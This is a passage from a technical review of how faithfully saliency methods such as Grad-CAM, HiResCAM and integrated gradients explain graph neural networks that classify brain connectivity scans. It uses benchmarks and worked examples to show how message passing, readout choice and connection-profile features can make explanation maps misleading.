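The size of the changes matters too. If they were too small to affect the network, any reasonable method should score close to 1, but integrated gradients did not. Either its maps were noisy, or the changes affected how the network processed the scan and GNNExplainer's maps failed to reflect this. A faithful map should change when the network's calculation changes. To tell these cases apart, the group would need to report how much the network's outputs changed, and increase the noise until GNNExplainer's maps also changed.

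Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. In *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict intelligence from the scans of 5,285 adolescents. They ranked its features with integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and measures the change in output. The correlations between the three rankings were all above 0.99.

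The methods can agree this closely because they do almost the same calculation. For a linear model, f = Σ w_k x_k, the derivative with respect to feature k is always w_k, so integrated gradients gives the score w_k(x_k − x′_k). The occlusion score, which is the drop in output when x′_k replaces x_k, is exactly the same. If a network is close to linear over the range of the data, the methods have to agree. The shared ranking then probably describes the effect of each feature alone fairly well, but three methods provide little more evidence than one.

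A 2026 extension of RE-CONFIRM, with code in SCSE-Biomedical-Computing-Group's *RE-CONFIRM*, covers foundation models, which researchers train on large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. The extension uses dynamic functional connectivity, which tracks how correlations between brain regions change during a scan, and adds a version of Fidelity+ that covers time as well as space. It also includes two measures based on hubs, the most connected regions. These measures may give higher scores to maps that look like a typical brain network, which is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness.

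### What the tests imply for Grad-CAM

No study appears to have fully tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness on brain graphs. Qin and colleagues came closest when they deleted their top 14 regions, but they did not compare this with deleting other regions.

Results for other gradient methods don't show whether Grad-CAM's maps are accurate. Integrated gradients scores the features or edges that enter the network, so a researcher can test the scores by deleting those same features or edges. Grad-CAM usually scores the rows of the last layer, each of which mixes information from several nodes, and it averages their gradients, which can discard differences that integrated gradients keeps. Integrated gradients could therefore produce accurate maps for a GNN while Grad-CAM produces misleading ones.

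The best method also differs between tests. GNNExplainer beat gradient methods in two tests of graph networks. Integrated gradients came first in the test of a network without a graph, but that test did not include GNNExplainer. *Extracting Interpretable Brain Biomarkers from Deep Learning Models Trained on rs-fMRI Data* favours DeepLIFT, which lost to GNNExplainer in the study by Hu and colleagues. Because the rankings depend so much on the network and the test, it is hard to predict where Grad-CAM would rank.

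Most of these tests could include Grad-CAM with little extra work. RE-CONFIRM's randomisation tests need only a set of non-negative scores, which Grad-CAM provides after ReLU. In deletion tests, it would be especially useful to compare Grad-CAM with two simple baselines, one ranking regions by the strength of their connections and the other by the size of their features in the last layer. If Grad-CAM did no better than the feature-size baseline, its gradients would not be improving the map.

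## Do saliency methods find the right answer when it is known?

With real brain scans, researchers don't know which regions a network relies on, so they also test saliency methods on graphs where the right answer is known, such as those with a planted signal. They check whether the maps highlight the right part of each graph.

Two common scores compare a map with the correct answer. The Jaccard index is the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. The AUC here measures how well the map ranks correct nodes above wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance.

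### When the network uses something else

As in the example of houses and rings, a network can solve the task without relying on the planted signal. Suppose a researcher creates artificial patients by adding half of region B's activity to region A's. If A was uncorrelated with every other region, its correlation with B rises from 0 to 0.45. If B also has a correlation of 0.8 with region C, A's correlation with C rises from 0 to 0.36. A network could then classify people from the A–C connection alone, and a faithful map would fail the test because it would highlight A–C instead of the planted A–B connection.

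Faber and colleagues made this objection to planted-signal tests in 2021. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, add that in some datasets even randomly chosen nodes recover the answer, and that a poorly trained network may rely on something unrelated to the planted signal. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the saliency method failed or the network relied on something else.

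### Networks with known rules

If a network's weights are set by hand, its rule is known in advance. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) does this for a network that classifies nodes, and works out mathematically which edges could change a classification if removed. The methods tested often marked unimportant edges as important, and some were numerically unstable. Correcting the edge rankings after the calculation and rescaling the network's weights both helped.

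Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern in real molecules. A message passes between two atoms only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit the pattern. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, so a learned shortcut could not explain a wrong map.

The researchers gave each network two alternative readouts. If p_i is the product of atom i's final features, which is positive only where the pattern is complete, the readouts are

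r₁ = max_i p_i

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Π_i ReLU(1 − p_i))

r₁ and r₂ give the same classifications, but plain gradient maps did well with r₁ and failed with r₂. Once any p_i reaches 1, r₂ stays at 1, so every gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, which also uses gradients along the path to that point, improved with r₂. It ranked all of the pattern's atoms above all other atoms for 11 of the 14 patterns, compared with one pattern under r₁.

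Matuszek and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it weights channels by averages of the same kind of gradient, so its map would be blank under r₂. A completely blank map is unlikely for networks that classify brain scans, because they usually end in a linear layer, which has no flat stretch like the one in r₂. The example still shows that a gradient method can fail on a network that classifies perfectly.

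Integrated gradients made mistakes too. In one molecule, it scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than some atoms within it, although the carbon had no effect on the output. The researchers also built two networks that detect the same pattern and make identical predictions. Integrated gradients gave a perfect map for one, but for the other, which performs redundant calculations, it spread the scores over neighbouring atoms.

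Matuszek and colleagues warn against using these results to rank methods, because hand-built networks can't show how often each failure occurs in trained ones.

### A known signal in brain images

The closest study on brain scans is *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023). It used linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks, not GNNs. Its maps were mostly plain gradient maps, and none were made with Grad-CAM.

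The researchers first made artificial images of 32 × 32 pixels in three classes. Some patches of activity appeared in only one class, some in two and some in all three. The correct map for a class was its pattern minus the average pattern, so patches common to all classes did not count. The researchers scored each map by its correlation with the correct one. Every model classified the test images perfectly, but the quality of the maps varied widely.

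They then used scans from the Human Connectome Project to identify which of seven tasks a person was doing, such as a language or memory task. They estimated the correct map by subtracting a person's average activity across all tasks from their activity during one task. The models were between 91.3% and 99.2% accurate, and again the maps differed much more than the accuracies.

The best maps came from a convolutional network with adversarial training. In this training, an algorithm finds the small change to each scan that most reduces the probability of the correct task, and the network learns to classify the altered scan correctly. The changes were limited to roughly 10% of a standard deviation per voxel. The maps matched the estimated answer significantly better than those from the same network with ordinary training, while accuracy did not differ significantly (98.1% with adversarial training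 and 98.4% with ordinary training).

This does not prove that the maps became more faithful. As in the study by Thomas and colleagues, a network may need only some of the differences between tasks. Adversarial training also changes the network, which may have started to use more of the informative voxels. Both networks' maps could then be equally faithful.

A classifier that compares each image with the average image of each class produced the best maps on the simplest artificial images but, by the same measure, the worst maps on the real scans. A method's rank in a simple test with a planted answer may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on real data.

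McClure and colleagues also tested maps that multiply each gradient by the input. When they asked what would turn a language scan into a movement scan, these maps marked activity to remove but did not show that activity was missing around the central sulcus, next to the main movement area. This is because the product is close to zero wherever the input is. Grad-CAM also multiplies by feature values, but it usually takes them from a later layer, where a network can represent missing activity as a large value.

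### Grad-CAM's scores on other graphs

#### The first comparison on molecules

Pope and colleagues compared methods on three sets of molecules, where the network predicted whether a molecule enters the brain, inhibits an enzyme or activates the oestrogen receptor. They had no planted answer to check the maps against, so they measured how far accuracy fell after they deleted every atom with a saliency score above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the maps for the two classes differed. CAM and last-layer Grad-CAM had the same scores because they are equivalent in this network.

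| Measure | Method | Enters brain | Inhibits enzyme | Activates receptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Difference between class maps | Plain gradient | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| | Grad-CAM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain gradient's maps highlighted more than 99% of the atoms, so deleting those atoms removed almost the whole molecule. The resulting fall in accuracy makes the method appear best on the first measure, but it doesn't show whether the method ranks atoms correctly.

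Grad-CAM's near-perfect score on the second measure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Training a network with two logits changes the two classes' final weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the weights end up roughly opposite. An atom with a positive score for one class then tends to have a negative score for the other, which ReLU removes. The two maps would therefore hardly overlap even if their scores were wrong. Pope and colleagues' other measure fits this explanation, since the two Grad-CAM maps together covered 91–95% of the atoms.

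#### GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues provide the most useful scores for Grad-CAM. They developed GraphXAI, a software library that can generate graphs with planted shapes, and compared eight methods against random maps. In the main artificial dataset, the network classified nodes in a graph containing many five-node "houses". In three sets of molecules, it had to detect known chemical groups.

The researchers kept the top 25% of each map and calculated its Jaccard index. They also measured unfaithfulness by keeping the features of only the highlighted nodes. Unfaithfulness is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and approaches 1 as they change more. The "best" columns show the best result among all eight methods.

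| Data | Jaccard: Grad-CAM | Random | Best | Unfaithfulness: Grad-CAM | Random | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, GIN | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.324 | 0.452 | 0.579 | 0.254 |
| Houses, GCN | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.383 | 0.620 | 0.638 | 0.344 |
| Mutagenic groups | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.672 | 0.590 | 0.443 |
| Benzene rings | 0.291 | 0.108 | 0.371 | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.182 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.005 | 0.087 | 0.132 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.174 |

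On the house graphs, Grad-CAM matched the planted answer better than random maps did, but not closely. If a map and the answer have the same number of nodes, a Jaccard index of 0.222 means about 36% of the highlighted nodes are correct. SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected part of the graph, scored best on both measures for both types of network.

On the molecules, Grad-CAM's match with the known answer ranged from the best of all the methods to far below chance. It was also the least faithful method on all three sets, worse than random maps. Each gap between Grad-CAM and random maps is only about twice its statistical uncertainty, so the evidence that Grad-CAM was no better than random is stronger than the evidence that it was worse.

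The benzene results depend on which test researchers choose. Grad-CAM found the ring much more often than chance but had the worst unfaithfulness score, while integrated gradients had the best unfaithfulness score (0.182) but a Jaccard index of only 0.044, well below chance. The network may have recognised these molecules partly from atoms outside the ring, as in Faber and colleagues' objection. Or keeping only a quarter of the atoms' features may have produced unfamiliar inputs that happened to give integrated gradients a better score. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

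### Other gradient methods

#### When there is nothing to find

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) used 50,000 molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting a boron atom or counting rings. The researchers also tested maps for cases where the pattern was absent. They expected all atoms to have similar scores in these maps, and counted a map as correct if it had no statistical outliers.

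For a GIN, plain gradient maps had an average AUC of 0.82 when a pattern was present, but passed the second test for only 52% of molecules without one. GNNExplainer had a lower AUC, 0.54, but a higher pass rate, 69%. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM.

The second test makes an assumption that may not hold for a trained network. The network might use atoms that resemble part of an indole (a pair of joined rings) to classify a molecule as having none, and a faithful map could highlight those atoms. In Matuszek and colleagues' hand-built networks, gradient methods passed the same test on every molecule, probably because the output is flat at zero when the pattern is absent. Gradient maps may therefore fail on trained networks partly because of what those networks learned.

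In brain studies, then, a few bright regions on a map are not by themselves evidence that the network detected a sign of the disorder, since a map of a healthy control can have bright regions too.

#### Signals of different shapes

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of signal in artificial gene networks: a single gene, a hub with its neighbours, a group of interacting genes (a pathway), and a cascade that grows stronger at each step. The GNNs classified all the test data correctly. The researchers then measured how much of each map's total score fell on the genes with the planted signal.

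| Method | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. This method and integrated gradients did best on signals spread over several genes. But for a single gene, the plain gradient ranked the correct gene first every time, while integrated gradients did so 70% of the time.

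In the pathway test, GNNExplainer always ranked a correct gene first but put only half of its total score on the pathway. Part of a graph can be enough to preserve the prediction without including the whole signal, which may explain why the method did well in the deletion tests on brain data but poorly here. In *WOMBAT*, GNNExplainer was mostly no better than chance.

Higgins and colleagues then applied the methods to breast cancer data from 1,222 samples. Every sample used the same protein network with different levels of gene activity, much as every brain graph uses the same regions. Integrated gradients concentrated the scores among the direct neighbours of four well-known cancer genes, while the four genes themselves had an average score of zero. A few neighbours scored very highly, but most ranked low, and the AUC for ranking genes near the four cancer genes above other genes was about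 0.3, which is worse than chance.

Nobody knows which genes the network should have used, so the concentration around cancer genes makes the map plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the network. If message passing caused this pattern, a similar map of the brain could highlight the regions connected to an affected region and miss the region itself.

#### The same method on different networks

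In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed gradient scores for edges in eight types of graph model that classify nodes. They deleted the 10% of nearby edges with the highest scores and compared the effect with that of random deletion, using a measure that combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. A score of 0 on this measure is no better than random, and higher is better.

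Over eight datasets, GFT (a model pretrained on many graphs) averaged 31.3, GraphSAGE 27.2 and GIT (another pretrained model) 24.3. The others averaged 14.0 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models consistently gave edge scores that beat random deletion. But the averages suggest that the models differ in degree, since even UniGraph2, one of the weaker models, was 9.6 points better than random.

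On a dataset of linked Wikipedia articles, the same explanation method scored 51.8 on GraphSAGE and 23.7 on a GCN. A good result on one network therefore can't validate the method on another. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods without assuming a correct answer and also found that none was best everywhere.

### How far the results apply to brain graphs

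Grad-CAM's scores on molecules and planted shapes probably overestimate how well it would locate a signal in a brain graph. The benzene molecules in GraphXAI have about 21 atoms on average, each with about two neighbours. After three network layers, an atom's feature vector contains information from at most three bonds away, so a high score points to a small part of the molecule. In brain graphs as dense as Kim and Ye's, a region's feature vector can contain information from most of the cortex.

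The planted signals are also easier to learn than a psychiatric diagnosis. Many of the test networks were almost perfectly accurate, whereas Gallo and colleagues' classifiers for depression were not much better than guessing. A network that weak may rely on many small differences, some of them noise, instead of one clear pattern. Agarwal and colleagues found that maps were less faithful for larger signals. The average unfaithfulness was 0.75 for five-node houses and about 60% lower for triangles. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues also argue in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (2025) that simple planted shapes lead researchers to overestimate explanation methods.

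When every brain graph has the same regions, researchers can average maps over people. This reduces random errors, although a bias towards well-connected regions would remain. But fixed regions also encourage the use of flattening readouts, which work poorly with Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. Pope and colleagues' network used a mean readout, so their results don't cover this case.

Researchers could test Grad-CAM much more directly with existing scans. They could divide healthy people into two groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, and then plant a connection in one group by adding a shared signal to two brain regions. To match the difficulty of a real diagnosis, they could weaken the signal until the network's accuracy falls to between 60% and 75%. They would also have to delete the planted connection, and any others that carry the same signal, to find out which connections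 the network uses. None of the planted-signal studies described here did this with Grad-CAM on brain graphs.

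## How can the network's design separate the map from what the model uses?

Grad-CAM can give a misleading map even when the software correctly implements the formula. The formula scores each region from one row of the network's last layer, but message passing in brain GNNs mixes information from other regions into that row. The formula gives a channel the same weight in every region, but some readouts treat it differently depending on the region. Many networks also use connections that the map doesn't score.

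### Message passing mixes the regions

Suppose a brain graph has three regions, each connected to the other two by edges of weight 1, and the input values are 3, 0 and 0. Every region has degree 3, counting its connection to itself, so a GCN layer with W = 1 gives each region (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. With a mean readout and a class weight of 1, the logit is 1. Grad-CAM gives all three regions the same score, although only the first had a nonzero input.

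The scores are correct for the rows of the last layer, because each row supplies a third of the logit. The mistake is to treat row 2 as region 2. Computing the scores at the input avoids this mistake. The derivative of the logit with respect to each input value is 1/3, and multiplying by the input values gives scores of 1, 0 and 0. Even these scores only locate the signal in one person's scan. The network would give the same logit if the signal came from region 3, so it has not learned anything specific to region 1.

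Brain graphs can come close to this extreme. Gallo and colleagues kept the strongest 50% of connections among 112 regions, so a region has about 56 neighbours. One GCN layer gives the region's own features a weight of about 1/57, or less than 2%. In a random graph of this density, two regions without an edge between them would still share about 28 neighbours, so two layers could pass information between them. Real brain graphs are more clustered, and some pairs share fewer neighbours, but two layers should still connect almost every pair.

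Han, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real scans in *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*. They trained three types of graph network on four datasets and varied the share of connections they kept. As the graphs became denser, the rows of the last layer generally became more alike, and the predictions got worse. The correlation between similarity and performance was negative and statistically significant for every network and dataset. Density changed both, so the correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the worse predictions.

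In any case, if the rows are almost the same, their Grad-CAM scores are too, so the ranking of regions depends on tiny differences. Rescaling the map then hides how small those differences are. For example, scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

Some networks limit the mixing with residual connections, which carry features past the message-passing step unchanged. Han and colleagues found that two such networks, NeuroGraph and BrainNetTF, each performed about equally well at every graph density, but did worse on dense graphs without these connections. Residual connections can create a different gap in the map, because Grad-CAM at the last message-passing layer misses any features that a connection carries straight to the classifier.

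### Averaging the gradients can hide or invent a contribution

Flattening lets the classifier learn a separate weight for each region. Suppose the last layer has one channel and two regions, with activations (feature values) a = 3 and b = 1, and the logit is

y = 2a − 2b = 4

The gradients are 2 and −2, so their average is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, although the logit depends on both regions. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 6 and −2, which sum to the logit.

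Averaging can also give a high score to a region that the classifier does not use. Suppose the logit is y = 2a + 0b, where a = 1 and b = 5 are the activations of regions A and B. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives region A a score of 1 and region B a score of 5, but changing b would not change the logit. Gradient times activation gives the correct scores, 2 and 0.

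Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found a similar error in images. They trained a network that could not use the lower part of the picture, and most CAM-based methods still gave positive scores to that part.

#### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging step. In the notation for brain graphs, their score is

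HiResCAM(n) = Σ_k (∂y/∂H_nk) H_nk

Xing and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used the same product in their brain studies, although they called their methods Grad-CAM.

The argument for HiResCAM is short. If one linear layer follows the flattened features, the logit is

y = Σ_n Σ_k w_nk H_nk + b

The derivative with respect to H_nk is w_nk, so a region's score is exactly the sum of the terms it adds to the logit. Grad-CAM replaces w_nk with the channel's average weight over all regions, a value the network never uses.

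Draelos and Carin trained two networks on photographs of everyday objects and measured how far each map was from the true terms of the logit. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero because its formula defines the true terms, so the experiment tests only Grad-CAM.

The researchers also asked 42 online workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-label pairs. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object. So the less faithful map tended to look more convincing. The fMRI study by Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the more plausible maps tending to be less faithful.

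*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends Grad-CAM to three-dimensional scans by averaging the gradients over height, width and depth, and warns that Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant locations. In two examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A reader can see that the heart is the wrong place to look for a lung abnormality. The same error would be much harder to notice in a map for depression, because earlier studies have linked so many brain regions to the disorder.

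#### Which readouts are safe

With a mean or sum readout, each channel has the same gradient in every region, whatever layers come next. Averaging the gradients across regions therefore loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, apart from a constant factor if the code sums the gradients instead of averaging them. The table compares the scores before ReLU. "Exact" means that each score equals what that row adds to the logit.

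| Readout and later layers | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or sum, then one linear layer | Exact | Exact |
| Mean or sum, then several layers | Same as HiResCAM | No guarantee |
| Flattening, then one linear layer | Can be blank or credit unused rows | Exact |
| Flattening, then several layers | Can be blank or credit unused rows | No guarantee |
| Maximum over regions | Credits rows that were not the maximum | Credits only the row with the maximum |

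Flattening, the readout that did best in the *BrainGB* benchmark, is therefore a poor match for Grad-CAM.

When several layers follow, HiResCAM loses its guarantee because a row's effect can depend on the other rows. Suppose y = ReLU(a − b), with a = 3 and b = 1. The HiResCAM scores, 3 and −1, sum to the logit of 2. But deleting region A (setting a to 0) lowers the logit by 2 rather than 3, because ReLU stops it from falling below zero.

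Even an exact score applies only to a row of the last layer. In the graph with inputs of 3, 0 and 0, HiResCAM gives the same misleading map as Grad-CAM, because the network mixes the nodes' values before the layer that both methods score.

### Connection profiles spread one region's signal over every node

The features can cause the same confusion without any message passing. Suppose the correlation between regions A and B is 0.6, between A and C 0.3, and between B and C 0.5. Each node's features are its connection profile, with zeros on the diagonal of the matrix:

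| Node | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the network has learned to add up only the values in the first column, which gives a logit of 0.9. These values all describe connections of region A, but they are stored in the rows for B and C. Grad-CAM therefore gives B a score of 0.6, C 0.3 and A zero.

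If the researcher leaves ones on the diagonal, A scores 1 and ranks first. But this score comes from A's correlation with itself, which is 1 in everyone and so holds no information about the person.

The researcher can avoid both errors by scoring the connections in the input and adding the scores of each connection's two copies. Connection A–B then scores 0.6, A–C scores 0.3 and B–C scores zero. Adding up each region's connections gives 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. B and C still get some credit because each connection counts towards both regions it joins.

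Message passing makes the problem worse. If the correlation matrix R supplies both the edge weights and the features, one layer without scaling computes R × R before it applies the trained weights. The value in row i and column j is

Σ_k R_ik R_kj

The second factor is a correlation between regions k and j, so the row for region i contains information about connections that don't involve region i.

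Profiles also overlap heavily. Han and colleagues calculated the profiles' effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe all the profiles in one brain. It was 26 for the 200 regions in their ABIDE data and 34 for the 360 regions in ABCD, a large study of children in the United States. Many different sets of regions can therefore give a network almost the same information. A faithful map should show the set that the trained network uses, even if another would have worked equally well.

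### Flat gradients and missing negative evidence

A part of the network that is inactive for a particular person has a gradient of zero. Suppose the network treats a weak connection as a sign of depression, and one unit adds

h = ReLU(0.5 − s)

to the logit, where s is the strength of the connection. For someone with s = 0.8, both h and its gradient are zero, so a gradient method gives the connection no score. But the strong connection is part of the reason the logit is low. With s = 0, the logit would be 0.5 higher. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the connection a score of −0.5, which correctly marks it as evidence against depression.

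Grad-CAM could miss this evidence because the gradient may be zero, and even if it isn't, the final ReLU removes any region whose total is negative.

GNNExplainer also tends to discard negative evidence, according to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that, for a one-layer linear network, GNNExplainer keeps exactly the edges that raise the predicted class's score. The researchers then trained such a network to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When a node had more red neighbours, GNNExplainer gave its edges to blue neighbours a score of about zero, the same as its edges to irrelevant grey ones.

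Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target recovered the missing edges. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a result with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the edge-weight gradients, which identified both kinds of evidence. In a version with three colours, however, the gradients no longer marked edges to other colours as negative. The network can learn positive evidence for each class separately, so evidence for blue need not lower the score for red.

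The same can happen in a brain classifier with separate logits for patients and controls. A connection that raises the control logit may leave the patient logit unchanged, so it would be missing from the patient map even without ReLU. A map of the difference between the two logits would include it.

### Connections without a score

Grad-CAM scores regions, but most differences between people's brain graphs are in the connections. Rezaei and colleagues scored each connection by averaging the scores of the two regions it joins. A connection between two high-scoring regions therefore gets a high score even if the network doesn't use it.

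An edge gradient measures the effect of an edge directly. If ω_ij is the weight of the edge between regions i and j, its score is

∂y/∂ω_ij

If a network uses correlation strengths as edge weights, multiplying this by ω_ij estimates the edge's contribution, just as with node features.

He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that this estimate can be exact in a linear GNN. A GNN uses the same edges in every layer, but the proof treats each layer's copy of an edge separately. The gradient for one copy of an edge with weight 1 then equals the drop in the logit from deleting only that copy.

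The result doesn't hold for the edge as a whole. Suppose a signal of 1 crosses an edge in the first layer and returns across it in the second, adding ω² to the logit. At ω = 1, the gradient with respect to ω is 2, but deleting the edge lowers the logit by 1.

In more complex networks, the gradient may even have the wrong sign. He, Rafiey and colleagues lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recalculated its gradient at each step. Few gradients changed sign in networks that classify nodes, but almost all did in networks that classify whole graphs, as most brain classifiers do. A positive gradient at full weight therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting the edge would lower the logit. The graphs represented molecules, proteins and sentences, so the share could differ for brain graphs.

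Brain graphs add another complication, because a correlation can appear in both the edges and the features. If A holds the edge weights and X the connection profiles, the full effect of a small change in one correlation is

dy/dR_ij = ∂y/∂A_ij + ∂y/∂A_ji + ∂y/∂X_ij + ∂y/∂X_ji

Edge gradients cover only the first two terms, and a map of the node features covers only the last two. If the researcher converts the edges to ones and zeros, the first two terms disappear, because a small change in a correlation usually doesn't change whether the edge exists. A larger change could still add or remove the edge, but gradients can't measure that effect.

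### Maps from different networks

If a network's design affects what it learns and how its map turns out, different designs should give different maps of the same data. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) tested this in *GRAFT*, using integrated gradients on 13 datasets in which GNNs classify nodes, such as web pages and scientific papers. They trained a GCN, a GAT, a GraphSAGE and a GIN on each dataset and listed the 20 most important input features for each class.

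The researchers then counted the features that appeared in the lists of at least three of the four networks. On Texas, a dataset of university web pages, these made up 53% of the top 20. The figure was 25% to 31% for datasets of scientific papers linked by citations, and 4% for Squirrel, a set of Wikipedia pages.

Even 4% is far more than chance, since four random lists of 20 from Squirrel's 2,089 features would give an average of about 0.04%. But the random start of training probably also contributes to the disagreement, because GCNs trained from different starts shared few top features on Squirrel too.

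The lists were more reliable when one feature was clearly useful. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then trained new networks. The feature ranked in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network they tested, and first in nine. Networks may therefore disagree most when the data contain many weak clues, as brain scans probably do for psychiatric disorders.

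#### Two networks for dementia

In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared maps from two kinds of image network that identify Alzheimer's disease. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network that combines information from small neighbourhoods of the image. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses attention to relate each patch to all the others. Both classified single slices from structural MRI scans after training on data from 2,754 people.

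The researchers averaged the maps of everyone the network classified as having Alzheimer's disease and kept the top 10% of pixels. They compared the two networks' maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If both areas are the same size, it equals the share of each map's highlighted pixels that are also highlighted in the other.

The highest values were 0.67 with LIME and 0.64 with plain gradients, both for coronal slices, which divide the front of the head from the back. For sagittal slices, which divide left from right, the maps had little or no overlap. Grad-CAM maps generally had little overlap.

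Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.10. If the brain filled 40% of the slice and both selections were confined to it but otherwise random, the coefficient would be about 0.25. The coronal values are well above both baselines. The coronal networks were also more accurate, with balanced accuracies of 75% and 79%, compared with 66% and 69% for the sagittal ones. More accurate networks may produce more similar maps because they have learned the same strong signs, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, but three views are too few to establish this.

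Part of the disagreement between the Grad-CAM maps may come from the method. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and Martin and colleagues had to use an adapted version for the transformer. Its average maps also highlighted some areas outside the brain, which they attribute to enlarging a coarse map or to the choice of layer.

#### Why disagreement is not proof of an error

Two networks can make the same predictions using different features. Suppose regions A and B have values a and b, which are equal in every scan. If one network computes y = 2a and another computes y = 2b, their outputs are always identical, but a correct map highlights only A for the first network and only B for the second. Martin and colleagues similarly note that dementia affects many brain areas at once, so different combinations of features can lead to the same prediction.

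Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either, because a method that favours well-connected regions will favour them in every network.

Deletion can help researchers tell these cases apart. They could delete the top regions in each network's map, one set at a time, from the input of both networks. If each network's output changes more when it loses its own top regions than when it loses the other network's, the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If the two sets have equal effects, the difference between the maps probably comes from noise or the method. The test would work poorly for regions as similar as A and B in the example, unless the researchers deleted only one of them.

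### Designs that make the map easier to check

#### Less message passing

A simple way to avoid mixing is to remove the edges, so that each row of the last layer depends only on that region's own features. Han and colleagues did this in their comparison, and the accuracy of the GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE fell consistently as they added edges back. For these networks, removing the edges improved the predictions as well as making the map easier to interpret, although connection profiles would still spread each region's signal over the other rows.

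An even simpler option is a linear model of the correlations,

y = Σ w_ij R_ij + b

where the sum includes each pair of regions once. The contribution of each connection is w_ij R_ij, so there is no need for a separate explanation method. Han and colleagues found that logistic regression, a model of this kind, did not differ significantly from the best graph networks in classifying autism or sex. For predicting intelligence, other simple models did as well as the best graph network.

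These comparisons used Pearson correlations from resting-state scans, with connection profiles as node features. Message passing might help with other kinds of brain graphs, such as those built from physical pathways between regions.

Han and colleagues also built a model with two pathways. A linear pathway uses the correlations directly, while a GAT takes its node features from each region's activity over time, which avoids the overlap between connection profiles. The table compares this model with the best other model for each dataset. Results for ABIDE and PNC, a dataset from Philadelphia, are AUCs on a scale from 0 to 1. The other results are correlations between predicted and actual intelligence scores.

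| Dataset | Task | Two pathways | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | Autism | 0.732 | 0.737 |
| PNC | Sex | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Human Connectome Project | Intelligence | 0.247 | 0.270 |
| ABCD | Intelligence | 0.358 | 0.348 |

Every difference is smaller than the standard deviations of the results, so the main advantage would be a clearer explanation. In the ABCD data, the two pathways highlighted different regions. The GAT's top 20 regions were mostly in the frontal and medial temporal cortex, while the linear pathway's largest positive weights were mainly in areas such as the insula and the frontal operculum.

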